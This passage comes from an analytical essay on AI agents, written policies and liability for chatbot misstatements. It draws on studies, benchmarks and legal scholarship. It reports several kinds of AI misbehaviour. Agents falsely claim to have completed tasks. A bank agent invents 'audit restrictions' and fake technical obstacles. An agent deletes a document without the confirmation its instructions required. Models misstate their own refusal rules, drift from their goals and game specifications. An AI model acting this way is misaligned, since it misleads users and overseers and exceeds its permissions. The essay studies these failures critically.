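In the same study, Li and colleagues measured how often agents finish what they say they have finished. They ran seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to produce files and other results. A language model extracted 509 separate requirements from the instructions and materials the agents could see. The agents met between 79.6 and 86.4 per cent of them.

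Official tests that the agents couldn't see then decided whether each task had succeeded. The share of runs that agents claimed to have finished was 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points higher than the share that passed. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest pass rate, at 71.3 per cent.

The paper says that every valid run without the researchers' safeguards ended in a claim of completion. The gap between claimed and actual success should then equal the failure rate, but it does so for only three of the seven models in the published figures. Kimi K3, for example, passed 60.9 per cent of runs and had a gap of 32.2 points, which leaves 6.9 per cent unexplained. Some of those runs may have ended without a claim. Either way, when an agent reports completion after nearly every run, its report tells the user almost nothing about whether it succeeded.

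Li and colleagues built a safeguard, SpecHarness, that takes this decision away from the agent. The agent can propose an action or ask to finish, but a separate program records a requirement as met only when it has evidence from an approved check, such as a test that a file exists in the right format. Requirements too vague to check remain advice. With SpecHarness, the average pass rate across the seven models rose from 61.1 to 73.1 per cent, and the average gap fell from 32.8 to 12.8 points.

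SpecHarness also gives agents feedback and a chance to repair their work, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the separate sign-off. When Li and colleagues removed only the program's power to record what had been achieved, GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate fell from 85.1 to 81.6 per cent, but its gap rose from 6.9 to 25.3 points. This suggests that the sign-off mainly prevents false claims of success, while the feedback and other checks improve the work more. The comparison is rough because the two versions didn't follow the same steps or use the same amount of computing.

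A second benchmark, GuideBench, is closer to the refund case because its 1,042 tasks require decisions under written guidelines. The agents got about one decision in seven wrong without SpecHarness and about one in eleven with it.

A language model also wrote the list of requirements that SpecHarness enforces. If that model dropped the exception for faulty goods, the separate program would hold every customer to 30 days and have evidence to support each refusal. But the shop's manager could check one list against the policy, which is much easier than checking every summary an agent makes.

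### When the agent rewrites the policy

An agent can also follow the written policy exactly and still do something the company didn't want. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, define a policy as a function that takes a situation and a proposed action and returns "permit" or "deny". The specified policy is the one in the documents that the agent receives. The required policy is the one that reflects what the organisation actually needs. A policy gap exists if the two disagree on at least one case:

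Gap = {(σ, a) : π_spec(σ, a) ≠ π_req(σ, a)}

Here σ is the situation, a is the action, and π_spec and π_req are the specified and required policies. In one of their examples, an airline's document lets the agent offer $50 per passenger to eligible customers who complain about a delayed flight and want to change or cancel their booking. An insured passenger complains about a delay but keeps the booking. The specified policy denies the $50 and the required policy permits it, so this case is in the gap between the two policies.

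Choi and colleagues would call the refund agent's lost exception an execution failure, in which the agent breaks the written policy. It is not a policy gap, because the shop's document contained the exception. They use "alignment failure" for an agent that violates the required policy by following the written one. Rewriting the shop's policy would not help an agent that loses half of it in the summary.

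PolicyBank, developed by Choi and colleagues, is a method for closing policy gaps before an agent serves the public. The agent keeps notes on what each kind of action requires. After each test, a second AI system reads the transcript and a tester's feedback, then adds a note, revises one or makes no change. Choi and colleagues tried this on τ-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, with 21 new airline tasks built around three policy gaps.

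Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 1 per cent of its attempts at these tasks with the written policy alone, 74 per cent with PolicyBank, and 90 per cent with clarifications written by people. PolicyBank thus closed 82 per cent of the gap between the written policy and the human clarifications. It needed feedback with explanations to do this, and the success rate was only 31 per cent when the feedback was just "pass" or "fail". PolicyBank was also less reliable over repeated attempts. The chance of getting a task right four times in a row averaged 48 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the human clarifications.

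One revision made the note too broad. The airline's document said that travel insurance gives a full refund if the customer cancels for health or weather reasons. The second AI system broadened the note after a test in which the expected answer allowed other reasons. The agent then allowed a voluntary cancellation that it should have refused. Further feedback led to a narrower note that separated unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. No money was lost in the test, but a working airline would have paid the refund.

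Nobody at an airline had authorised any of these revisions. Choi and colleagues took the required policy from τ-Bench's answer key, which in places contradicted the benchmark's policy document. They acknowledge that people would normally treat such conflicts as mistakes in the key and correct them. They followed the key instead, so their agents may have learned to depart from a written rule because of somebody's error. The paper also gives two versions of the required insurance rule, one covering "legitimate unforeseen circumstances" and the other covering any customer who states a reason.

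These choices are reasonable in an experiment on whether agents can learn from correction. In a company, though, a tester who writes that "compensation should have been offered" may be reporting what management wants or giving a personal opinion. If the agent saves the comment as policy, the tester has changed the effective rule without the authority to amend the written one. The notes are in ordinary language, so a manager could approve each one before the agent used it. Customer feedback would be a worse basis for revisions, since many customers would like a more generous refund policy.

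### How models read their developers' rules

Developers also write long documents about how their models should behave. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, a 2026 audit, splits Anthropic's document into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's into 197. Since the model applies these rules itself, how it interprets a vague phrase determines what the user gets.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measures how much AI models differ in reading the same rules. Five open models judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in 2023. On 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The figure was above 85 per cent for the rule that a reply must "indicate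 a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to judge in an ordinary reply such as a soup recipe.

He and colleagues measured disagreement as entropy, which is 0 when all the judges agree. With five judges and a yes-or-no question, it is about 0.72 if one dissents and 0.97 if they split three to two. For the five rules that caused the most disagreement, they then told the models how to interpret the text, for example by reading it narrowly or considering its purpose. The models generally agreed more with this guidance than without it, though some methods worked much better than others for a given rule.

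Rewording the rules helped too. In this test, a single model judged each reply under 12 different methods of interpretation. One rule said that a reply must "respect" everyone's privacy, property and other listed rights, and its average entropy was 0.345. Changing "respect" to "not infringe upon" lowered the entropy to 0.096, probably because most replies, like the soup recipe, have nothing to do with anyone's privacy. Such replies clearly don't infringe it, but it's debatable whether they respect it.

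The new wording may also require less, since respecting a right can mean protecting it as well as not interfering with it. He and colleagues point out that a duty to oppose torture differs from a ban on condoning it. Most of the seven people who reviewed the chosen revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But a developer that picks the wording that produces the most agreement could get a clear rule that it didn't intend.

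A larger test looked for cases where the rules conflict. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as a question about whether an internet company should charge poorer areas less. They gave the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In more than 70,000 cases the models' responses diverged sharply, with some favouring a value that others opposed.

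Much of that difference may come from the four companies wanting different things from their models, rather than from any misreading. The results for five OpenAI models are more useful because OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. On requests where the models disagreed most, all five broke the Model Spec 5 to 13 times as often as on other requests. Zhang and colleagues traced many of these failures to contradictions or ambiguities in the document. For example, models should assume that users mean well, but they should also restrict information that could be dangerous. A model that gets a risky question from someone who may be a researcher can't follow both instructions.

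Zhang and colleagues' judge models also disagreed about the rules. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro assessed whether replies complied with the Model Spec, and their agreement scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, Gemini approved of a reply that pushed back against the user's request, because the Model Spec describes a "conscientious employee" who may do so. Claude objected because the user had only asked for changes to a text, which the Model Spec allows. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents the document as a "north star" rather than a description of what OpenAI's models already do, and says that the company keeps updating the text as it finds new cases to cover.

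Some rules fail because their writers assumed a human reader. *No Attack Required* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose instructions required the user's confirmation "in interactive mode" before it deleted anything. The agent decided that the requirement didn't apply to an automated system and deleted a document without asking. The researchers examined 402 sets of instructions that people can install to give an agent new abilities, and in 120 of them ordinary requests led the agent to break a written safety rule. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read routine instructions as permission they had not been given.

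### Restrictions that nobody set

A model can also tell users about a limit that its developer or deployer never imposed. The clearest evidence comes from *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026), by researchers at the bank J.P. Morgan who wrote their agents' instructions and so knew what was in them. They used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as a banking agent that had to help customers but could not carry out their main request. They then removed its honest options for responding one at a time.

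While the agent could still share information, refer the customer elsewhere or admit to being an AI, it used those options and invented nothing in 360 turns. Once the researchers stopped it from sharing data, it began to cite "audit restrictions" that were not in its instructions. Under more pressure, it described a delayed "hand-off" between two computer systems, one of which it had made up. It invented technical obstacles like these in six of eight longer conversations.

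The test was deliberately unfair to the agent. Some of the instructions hinted at excuses, and the strictest version left no honest reply that satisfied every rule. The results therefore don't show how often a bank's customers would hear about imaginary audits. But ordinary companies tell their agents to stay in character, keep certain data private and avoid sending customers elsewhere, so a computer failure could leave an agent in a similar position. A customer who believes in the audit will probably wait for it to end instead of asking the bank what is wrong.

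Evidence about the limits chatbots state in ordinary use is weaker, because outsiders rarely know the developer's actual rule. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to reproduce text from Wikipedia. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 declined to reproduce the article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China and said the article's length made this impractical. But the researchers recorded GPT-4.1 reproducing longer articles more than 380 times. Length alone can't explain the refusal, though the real reason could have been a policy, the topic's sensitivity or chance.

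Asking a model about its rules doesn't reliably show how it will act. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to state their policies on 45 categories of harmful or sensitive requests, then tested their behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1 said it always refused requests for religious proselytising, but complied with them. Llama 3.3 claimed to refuse everything in 36 of the categories, but its behaviour matched those claims only about 21 per cent of the time. All four models stated the same type of rule in only five categories. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the models tested, also classified the stated rules, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

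A user who asks such a model whether it can help with a religious leaflet may give up after reading that it never does, even though a direct request would have worked. Neither answer shows whether DeepSeek ever set such a rule.

### A promise from an earlier agent

A customer may deal with several agents, one of which may have promised something the policy forbids. Suppose the shop's first agent tells a customer on day 20 that every product has a 60-day return period. On day 45 the customer brings back an unwanted kettle. The second agent, which handles the return, has correctly read the limit as 30 days and can see a record of the first conversation.

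There is a good argument for paying. The customer dealt with one shop and had no reason to care which agent was answering. They did what the shop's system told them they could, and it is now too late to return the kettle by day 30. If a correct answer would have led them to return it in time, the shop would profit from its own mistake by refusing to pay. A court might also order the shop to pay.

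However, the second agent may have no more power to change the policy than the first one had. The record shows that somebody said "60 days", but in Alglave and Cousot's terms a message about a permission is not the permission. If agents honour whatever they find in the record, a customer who coaxes a promise out of one agent can get the next to keep it. The record may also be a summary that changed "the customer says we offered 60 days" to "the customer has 60 days". And if later agents learn from past refunds, a few kind exceptions could make 60 days the shop's normal practice without any manager choosing it.

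Correcting the mistake is clearly right while the customer still has time to return the kettle. On day 45, a correction alone leaves the customer to bear the loss. Some promises are wrong to keep at any stage. If the first agent had promised to send a model the manufacturer had recalled for catching fire, the second agent should refuse to send it, and the shop could compensate the customer another way.

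For the ordinary late return, the second agent should check the shop's original log to confirm what the first agent said. Alglave and Cousot's format for recording events would help, since it includes who produced each message, when, and on what authority and evidence. The agent should then tell the customer that the limit is 30 days and that the shop gave them the wrong information. If the shop has authorised it to compensate customers for such mistakes, it can pay the £40. Otherwise, it should pass the case to a person who can. It should record the payment as compensation for a wrong answer, not as a return under a 60-day policy, so that the next agent to read the file doesn't think the limit is 60 days.

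## Is this a new kind of specification drift?

If the next agent takes 60 days as the limit, the shop will start refunding everyone who returns an item on day 45, including customers who never heard the original promise. This could be called specification drift. A specification is a written statement of how a system or institution should behave, such as the shop's returns policy. Drift here means a growing gap between that statement and the standard people actually apply. The term has no settled meaning, and software engineers and AI researchers use it and several similar phrases for other problems.

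### Departures from a standard

Programmers who let AI agents write code often give them a written specification first. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people who work this way, and most reported that the code and the document stopped matching. Suppose the document says that a session expires after 30 minutes. It is implementation drift if the agent builds one that lasts 60, and spec decay if the team later decides on 60 and nobody updates the document. Grabowski (2026), in *The Spec Growth Engine*, calls the growing mismatch "silent spec-code drift" and notes that researchers described "architectural erosion" long before AI agents wrote code. A developer's blog post, *Specification Drift and SLUMP* (2026), uses the phrase "specification drift" to describe how a coding agent gradually loses track of the user's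 instructions in a long session.

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time, as Arike, Donoway and colleagues define it in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, gives a mathematical version. Let H be the goal a person intended and A the goal the agent actually has. Drift means that

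I(H; A) ≪ H(H)

The left side, the mutual information, measures how much the agent's goal reveals about the intended one. The right side, the entropy of H, is the most the agent's goal could reveal. In Young's example, a garden owner wants native plants in a natural arrangement and never changes that wish, but the AI gardener plants imported tulips in perfect hexagons.

The law has the same role in Voroshilov's *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026). An agent at a simulated Hong Kong investment firm had to email clients who had agreed to marketing, while a manager sent six messages pressing for more recipients. When its instructions said who was eligible, the agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. Without that information, it did so in 13 of 15, and in one run it emailed 220 people when only 14 were eligible. Hong Kong's privacy law was the same in every run, and the emails did not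 change it.

Specification gaming happens when an AI system satisfies the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces it to flawed specifications, such as a reward that encourages behaviour the designers didn't want. The designers' purpose remains the standard, even though the specification fails to express it. *Agent Drift* (2026) compares gaming with the way agents can drift from their intended behaviour without retraining. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, use "drift" for the effect of successive modifications to a model. They suspect these modifications will generally make an aligned system misaligned eventually.

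These problems all fit the description of alignment in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), in which people specify how AI systems should act and then try to make the systems comply. The shop could have most of these problems, but a misstatement that its staff adopt is different.

| Problem | What happens in the shop | How the shop would fix it |
|---|---|---|
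| Implementation drift | The policy says 30 days, but a programmer sets the till to accept 60 | Reset the till |
| Spec decay | Managers choose 60 days and change the till, but forget the policy document | Update the document |
| Goal drift | After many angry messages, the refund agent tries to please customers instead of applying the policy | Bring the agent back to its instructions |
| Specification gaming | An agent scored on closing cases quickly closes returns without reading them | Change the scoring |
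| Adopted misstatement | The assistant says 60 days, and clerks who believe it start paying on day 45 | Correct the clerks, or decide to keep 60 days |

The contrast is weaker than it looks in the table, because software specifications don't always remain the standard either. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes design documents that fall out of date within a few rounds of work, until the code becomes "the de facto truth". People stop trusting the document and look at what the program does, without anyone having decided that the code should be the standard.

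Sometimes the makers of a specification change it openly after seeing what their systems do. *Jas* (2026) describes five versions of a program built from one specification. Two of them kept a colour's original hue when a user reduced its saturation to zero, leaving grey, although the specification didn't require this. The makers then changed the specification to require it of every version. Similarly, the shop's managers might change their policy to 60 days after seeing what the clerks do. Such a decision isn't drift, because it closes the gap between the written rule and what happens in practice.

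When a model and its specification disagree, outsiders may be unable to tell which one has changed. OpenAI updates its Model Spec and its models on separate schedules, and *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) points out that nobody outside the company knows which version of the spec a given model was trained on. Agarwal and colleagues similarly note that automatic checks can show that a document and a program disagree but not which of them is wrong.

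The shop's case is still distinctive in how the mistake takes effect. A program that keeps sessions open for 60 minutes has already changed what users get. An assistant that only answers questions can't refund anybody, so it changes the standard only if clerks, officials or judges believe its description and act on it.

### When has the rule moved?

A court order to compensate one customer doesn't change the shop's standard, because everyone else still has 30 days to return items. The standard does change if the clerks start accepting every return up to day 60, although the document is the same in both cases.

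A usable criterion for drift is whether people who never saw the misstatement are also treated according to it. The shop could test this by having someone who has never used the assistant try to return a kettle on day 45. If the clerk asks for a screenshot of the assistant's answer, the shop is honouring its assistant's mistakes. If the clerk gives the refund without asking, the effective rule is probably 60 days.

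Records would give a firmer answer than one visit. Suppose clerks used to accept 5 per cent of returns between days 31 and 60, as a favour. Since the assistant began saying "60 days", they have accepted 80 per cent of such returns from customers who had asked it. If they still accept only 5 per cent from everyone else, there has been no drift. If they now accept 70 per cent from everyone else, the mistake has spread to people who never saw it. The shop would also have to rule out other causes, such as a more generous new manager.

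A customer who first hears the wrong rule when the shop applies it hasn't "seen" it in the relevant sense. If a refund agent keeps using a summary that leaves out the exception for faulty goods, it will quote the summary to each customer it refuses. Those customers had no part in the mistake, so this counts as drift under the criterion.

The criterion doesn't measure harm. A thousand customers could lose refunds because they believed the refund limit was 14 days, even if the rule never drifted. Drift to a 60-day limit could also please nearly everyone, though not the shop's owner.

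A company could easily be misled if it looks for drift by comparing its assistant's answers with its clerks' decisions. At first the assistant says 60 and the clerks pay up to 30, so the comparison shows a gap. Once the clerks adopt the mistake, the gap disappears even though the mistake remains. Goal-drift tests avoid this by keeping the intended goal fixed. The company has to do the same, by comparing both the answers and the refunds with the policy its managers adopted.

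AI agents can also adopt a departure from their instructions that they would not have started. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise profit in a simulated investment fund, while messages pressed them to cut emissions instead. The drift score was 0 if all the money was in the right shares and 1 if it was all in the wrong ones. Over 30 rounds, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near 0.

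Menon and colleagues then gave the other models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten more rounds. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, mostly moved further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. The test used a single record, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the agents had the correct instructions the whole time. A refund agent that inherits a file full of day-45 refunds might likewise keep paying them, even with the 30-day policy in its instructions.

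### The case that nothing is new

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that police officers, teachers, social workers and others who deal directly with the public make policy as well as carry it out. They have too many cases and too little time, so they develop routines and shortcuts, which become the policy for the people they deal with.

Suppose the police on a road with a 30 mph limit only stop drivers who exceed 36. Even though the sign is clear, everyone who drives there lives under a limit of 36, including people who have never spoken to a police officer. The officers know what the sign says, whereas clerks who trust the assistant think they are following the policy. But a recruit who learns "36" from colleagues may believe it is the rule, and then the two cases look much the same.

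The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied something closer to an AI misstatement, because the people who supplied the questionable version of the law held no public office. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left much of what employers had to do unclear. Companies responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations. The federal statutes did not require these measures, and research has found that many do little to prevent discrimination. Edelman argued that judges nonetheless came to accept employers' own version of compliance, a process she called legal endogeneity.

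Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested this in *When organizations rule* (2011), using 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, which they sampled by taking every fiftieth eligible opinion in date order. For each of 45 types of employer structure, trained law students recorded whether the judge mentioned it, treated it as relevant to whether discrimination had happened, or deferred to it. Judges counted as deferring if they used the structure as evidence that there was no discrimination, either without examining whether it worked or despite strong evidence that it didn't. Both relevance and deference increased over the period.

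A New York decision from 2000 is one example of deference. An employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. Under her employer's policy, she was supposed to report harassment to her immediate supervisor first, and the policy included no promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these features but said that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the employer.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same sample to see which side won. On average, judges deferred to 0.40 structures per opinion and scrutinised 0.42, so they accepted about half of the structures they considered without examining them. Employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred, even after the researchers controlled for the judges' politics, the year and the type of claim. This doesn't prove that deference changed the results, since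 a judge who had already decided for the employer might mention its policy just to complete the opinion. But the pattern was strongest among liberal judges, which makes sympathy for employers a less likely explanation.

Edelman's finding meets most of the criterion, because an employee who has never read the company's grievance procedure can lose a discrimination case partly because the company has one. Unlike in the shop's case, though, the law was vague. Judges had to decide what counts as evidence of discrimination, and they may have answered an open question badly rather than replaced a clear rule with a wrong one. Horace Wood's rule on employment suggests that a confident restatement can also help settle the law even if its writer holds no office.

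### What could be new

The first argument that this drift is new is that one model answers millions of people, while a police officer deals with a few thousand. This is a difference of degree, and not always a large one, because official forms and standard leases also reach millions. For example, the form that misled Charles Richmond about his pension was out of date for everyone who used it.

A more serious difference from Lipsky's officials is that an AI system's errors are correlated. If one clerk wrongly refuses someone, that person can try another, but this won't help if every clerk consults the same model. The same mistake can also affect the checks meant to catch it. Agarwal and colleagues warn that when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can affect all three. A shop that uses one model to answer customers, write staff training notes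 and audit refunds runs the same risk. A wrong instruction from head office would have much the same effect, so this too is a difference of degree. It may still determine whether a rule changes, because shared mistakes can pass the threshold in the coordination model when scattered ones would not.

Speed is another difference. The process Edelman describes took decades, but a model update can change an answer for everyone overnight. Grabowski makes a similar argument about software, where specifications and code have always drifted apart, but the damage now builds up faster because AI agents write several hundred lines a minute from an outdated document.

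The best argument that this kind of drift is new is that the mistakes are private. In the past, a mistake that reached many people was usually public. Anyone could buy Wood's treatise, including lawyers who disagreed with it. A clerk's spoken mistake was private, but it reached one person at a time. A chatbot can repeat the same mistake to a million people in separate conversations that the rule-maker never sees. The users often keep no copy, and the shop can't see the developer's logs, if they exist.

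Even this combination has a precedent, since a mistake in the IRS's system for its telephone staff could reach thousands of callers in private calls. But the IRS owned that system and could correct it. Managers at the shop don't control ChatGPT's answers about the shop's returns policy. They can ask it the question and check the answer, but this tests only the wording, language and location they think to try.

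A general assistant holds no office, which makes it different in kind from Lipsky's officials, who have authority to handle cases even when they handle them badly. This lack of authority isn't new, since Edelman's employers and Wood had no authority to declare the law either. But they had a reason to promote their version. Employers gained from it, and their lawyers argued for it in court. Nobody pays a lawyer to defend ChatGPT's claim that a shop gives 60 days. A general assistant's mistakes may therefore be less likely to reach a court and be adopted there, but opponents are also less likely to notice them and argue back.

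The present evidence favors the argument that this is not new. The known examples of AI misstatements affecting rules mostly involve people who saw the statement or were parties to a court case. The court orders that relied on invented precedents bound only the parties. Nobody has yet traced a chatbot's wrong version of a rule into the way officials or businesses treat people who never asked it. Decades of research support Lipsky's and Edelman's accounts, while the argument for novelty rests mostly on what the technology makes possible.

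### What finding would decide it?

If AI only adds to an old process of drift, wrong versions of a rule should vary from office to office, or spread through familiar channels such as training courses, lawyers' memos and standard forms. If AI creates a new process, the same wrong version should appear at about the same time in places whose only connection is that they use the same model.

Tenancy law would be a good place to look. Researchers would need a clear rule, such as one month's notice, and a record of when a widely used model began misstating it as two months. They could then collect letters that several hundred letting agents sent before and after that date, and check how much notice the agents demanded from tenants who had never asked a chatbot. The wrong answer should be invented or borrowed from another jurisdiction, because agents might remember an outdated rule for themselves.

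If agents with no common lawyer, trade body or supplier of forms all began demanding two months' notice soon after the model began giving that figure, and those who used it most changed first, that would be evidence of a new kind of drift. The evidence would be stronger if agents who used a different model, one that gave the correct answer, kept to one month. If the mistaken agents had bought the same standard lease, the old explanation would be enough, unless the supplier had copied the notice period from a chatbot. Even then, the mistake would have reached tenants by an old route, through a standard lease.

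## Who should correct the misstatement, and how?

If letting agents picked up a false notice period from a chatbot, correcting the chatbot wouldn't change the letters they had already sent. Tenants who had paid an extra month's rent would still have lost that money, and a legislature might decide that two months is the better rule. Correcting a misstatement therefore involves stopping the wrong answer, telling the people who received it, settling any compensation owed, and deciding whether the written rule should change.

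The best person for each task depends on who can detect the mistake, who can fix it most cheaply, and who has authority over the rule. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should try to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to put the cost of an accident on whoever could have prevented it at the least expense, the "cheapest cost avoider", so that they have a reason to prevent the next one.

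The shop meets all three tests when its own assistant misstates the policy. It knows the policy, can change the assistant's answers, and has the authority to change the policy itself. If ChatGPT misstates the policy, the shop is still the most likely to recognise the mistake, but only OpenAI can change the answer or find the people who saw it.

| Task | The shop's own assistant is wrong | ChatGPT is wrong about the shop |
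|---|---|---|
| Stop the wrong answer | The shop | OpenAI, once somebody reports it |
| Tell the people who received it | The shop, from its chat and order records | OpenAI; the shop can only post a general notice |
| Settle what they are owed | The shop, or a court if it refuses | A court, if the customer has any claim |
| Decide whether the policy should change | The shop's managers | The shop's managers |

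Courts can settle claims, but they detect very few misstatements because they have to wait for someone to sue. The model can sometimes correct itself during a conversation, for instance by rereading the policy before the customer leaves. It usually can't reach customers from earlier conversations, and it has no authority over the policy.

Customers could also check the answers themselves, though they would have to check every one because they don't know which is wrong. If 10,000 customers each spent two minutes finding the returns policy, that would take about 333 hours and cost $8,000 at $24 an hour for their time. The shop could probably test its assistant's answers about returns for a similar sum, and the results would help later customers too.

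### Who pays for the late returns?

An example with invented numbers shows how the law on compensation affects the shop's reasons to test. The assistant tells 10,000 customers that they have 60 days to return goods, although the policy gives them 30. Of them, 400 return unwanted $50 purchases after day 30. If they had known the rule, 100 would have returned the goods in time and the other 300 would have kept them. The shop can't resell returned goods.

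The law could make the shop honour the statement, make it compensate only customers who lost a refund by relying on the statement, or let it enforce the policy as written.

| | Shop pays these 400 customers | Shop would have paid without the mistake | What the mistake costs the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honour the statement | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Compensate reliance | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
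| Enforce the text | $0 | $5,000 | –$5,000 (a gain) |

Suppose testing that would have prevented the mistake costs $8,000. Only a shop that has to honour the statement has a financial reason to pay for the testing. A shop that compensates reliance pays $5,000 whether or not its assistant is right, so testing would save it nothing. A shop that can enforce the written rule would spend $8,000 on testing and also lose the $5,000 it gains from the mistake.

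Honouring the statement is also simpler to administer. To compensate only the customers who relied on it, someone has to work out which 100 of the 400 would have come in time. All 400 can say they would have, and few will have proof.

Even a duty to honour the statement gives the shop a financial reason to test only if enough customers insist on their refunds. The testing pays for itself if the shop would otherwise refund more than 260 of the 400 late returns, or 65 per cent. Fewer customers than that may insist, since people tend to think that the fine print binds them even after a seller has misled them.

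That doesn't mean the shop should buy the testing. If the shop enforces the text, the 100 customers lose a total of $5,000, which is less than the testing costs. The other 300 make a pointless trip to the shop. If each trip costs them $10, the total harm is $8,000, which equals the cost of the testing. An economist might count less harm, because the shop gains the $5,000 that the customers lose. But the same tests would probably catch other mistakes.

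A regulator could use the threat of a fine to give the shop a reason to test, without requiring it to pay the 300 customers who lost only a trip. If the shop compensates customers who relied on the misstatement, an expected fine of more than $8,000 is enough, such as a one-in-ten chance of paying $100,000. If the shop can enforce the written rule instead, the expected fine has to exceed $13,000 because it must also outweigh the shop's gain from the mistake.

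### The price of honouring every answer

A shop that must honour whatever its assistant says may make the assistant say very little, for example by having it answer every question about returns with a link to the policy. Aesthetify did something similar when it set its chatbot to give neutral answers about specialists. Such answers can't mislead anyone, but they don't help a customer who can't understand the policy.

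The shop could also withdraw the assistant. Schneier and Sanders accept that companies may be unable to run AI lawyers and doctors profitably if they are liable for what these systems say, and they write, "We're OK with this outcome." They compare such systems to untrustworthy people, whom the law doesn't have to accommodate either. Their argument is persuasive if the alternative is a competent lawyer, but less so if it is no advice, or a phone line as unreliable as the Canadian tax agency's.

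If the law made every promise binding, some customers would also try to talk the assistant into making one. The customer who spent an hour coaxing a small business's chatbot into an 80 per cent discount had little to lose by trying, and would have much more to gain under such a law. Courts can deal with this by protecting only customers who reasonably believed the answer. The business would need a record of the whole conversation, since a screenshot of the last message wouldn't show how the customer got the promise.

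A duty to honour the answer makes most sense when the shop set the rule itself, the sum is modest, and the customer asked an ordinary question, because these drawbacks are smallest then. For a large order or a strange promise, it is safer to have the shop compensate the customer for what they lost by relying on the answer, even though this gives the shop less reason to test its AI system.

### Should the law treat a chatbot like an employee?

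Schneier and Sanders argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their mistakes, and it must honor contracts that its human agents sign in its name. If it could escape these obligations by using AI, it would have a reason to replace its staff with less reliable software.

Schneier and Sanders apply the same reasoning to Google's AI Overviews. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields internet companies from liability for what other people post. Schneier and Sanders think an overview is different because the AI rewrites its sources, much as a journalist would. They estimate that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, which is what a 10 per cent error rate would give on five trillion searches a year. The estimate is too high because not every search produces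 an overview.

It isn't always obvious who has deployed an AI agent. Visa and OpenAI have announced agents that will make purchases for people, and Schneier and Sanders ask whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase that the customer didn't want. Suppose such an agent buys a kettle because it misreads the shop's return period as 60 days. The shop has done nothing wrong. The customer started the agent, but the companies that built it can test how well it reads policies, so Calabresi's approach would put the cost on them.

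English law comes close to Schneier and Sanders's position through different reasoning. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, published one on AI in July 2026. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs even if the employer did nothing wrong, but it requires a person who committed the wrong, and an AI system isn't a legal person.

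A business can still be liable for a chatbot's false statement if it adopted the statement, authorised it or held it out as its own. The shop does this fairly clearly by putting an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* notes that no English court has yet decided whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf" of a person or company. Under the Competition and Markets Authority's simpler guidance, businesses are responsible for their AI agents just as they are for their employees, but the guidance concerns consumer law and doesn't settle private negligence claims.

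The comparison with employees has another weakness. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses the law and economics of agency to analyse AI systems. He argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling an agent, might not work if its decisions are impossible to interpret and it acts at great speed and scale. A clerk who keeps misstating the returns policy can lose a bonus or a job, but an AI system has neither, so any penalty has to influence the people who choose, test and supervise it.

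The Hangzhou court worried instead that the law would require too much of developers, because it thought reviewing every answer was technically impossible. For a general assistant, this is a fair point until somebody reports a mistake, after which the developer no longer has to search for it. If the shop sends OpenAI its policy and an example of the wrong answer, OpenAI can have ChatGPT check the policy page before answering questions about the shop. A duty to act on such reports would combine the shop's knowledge of the policy with OpenAI's control over the answer. It wouldn't help customers who received the wrong answer before the report.

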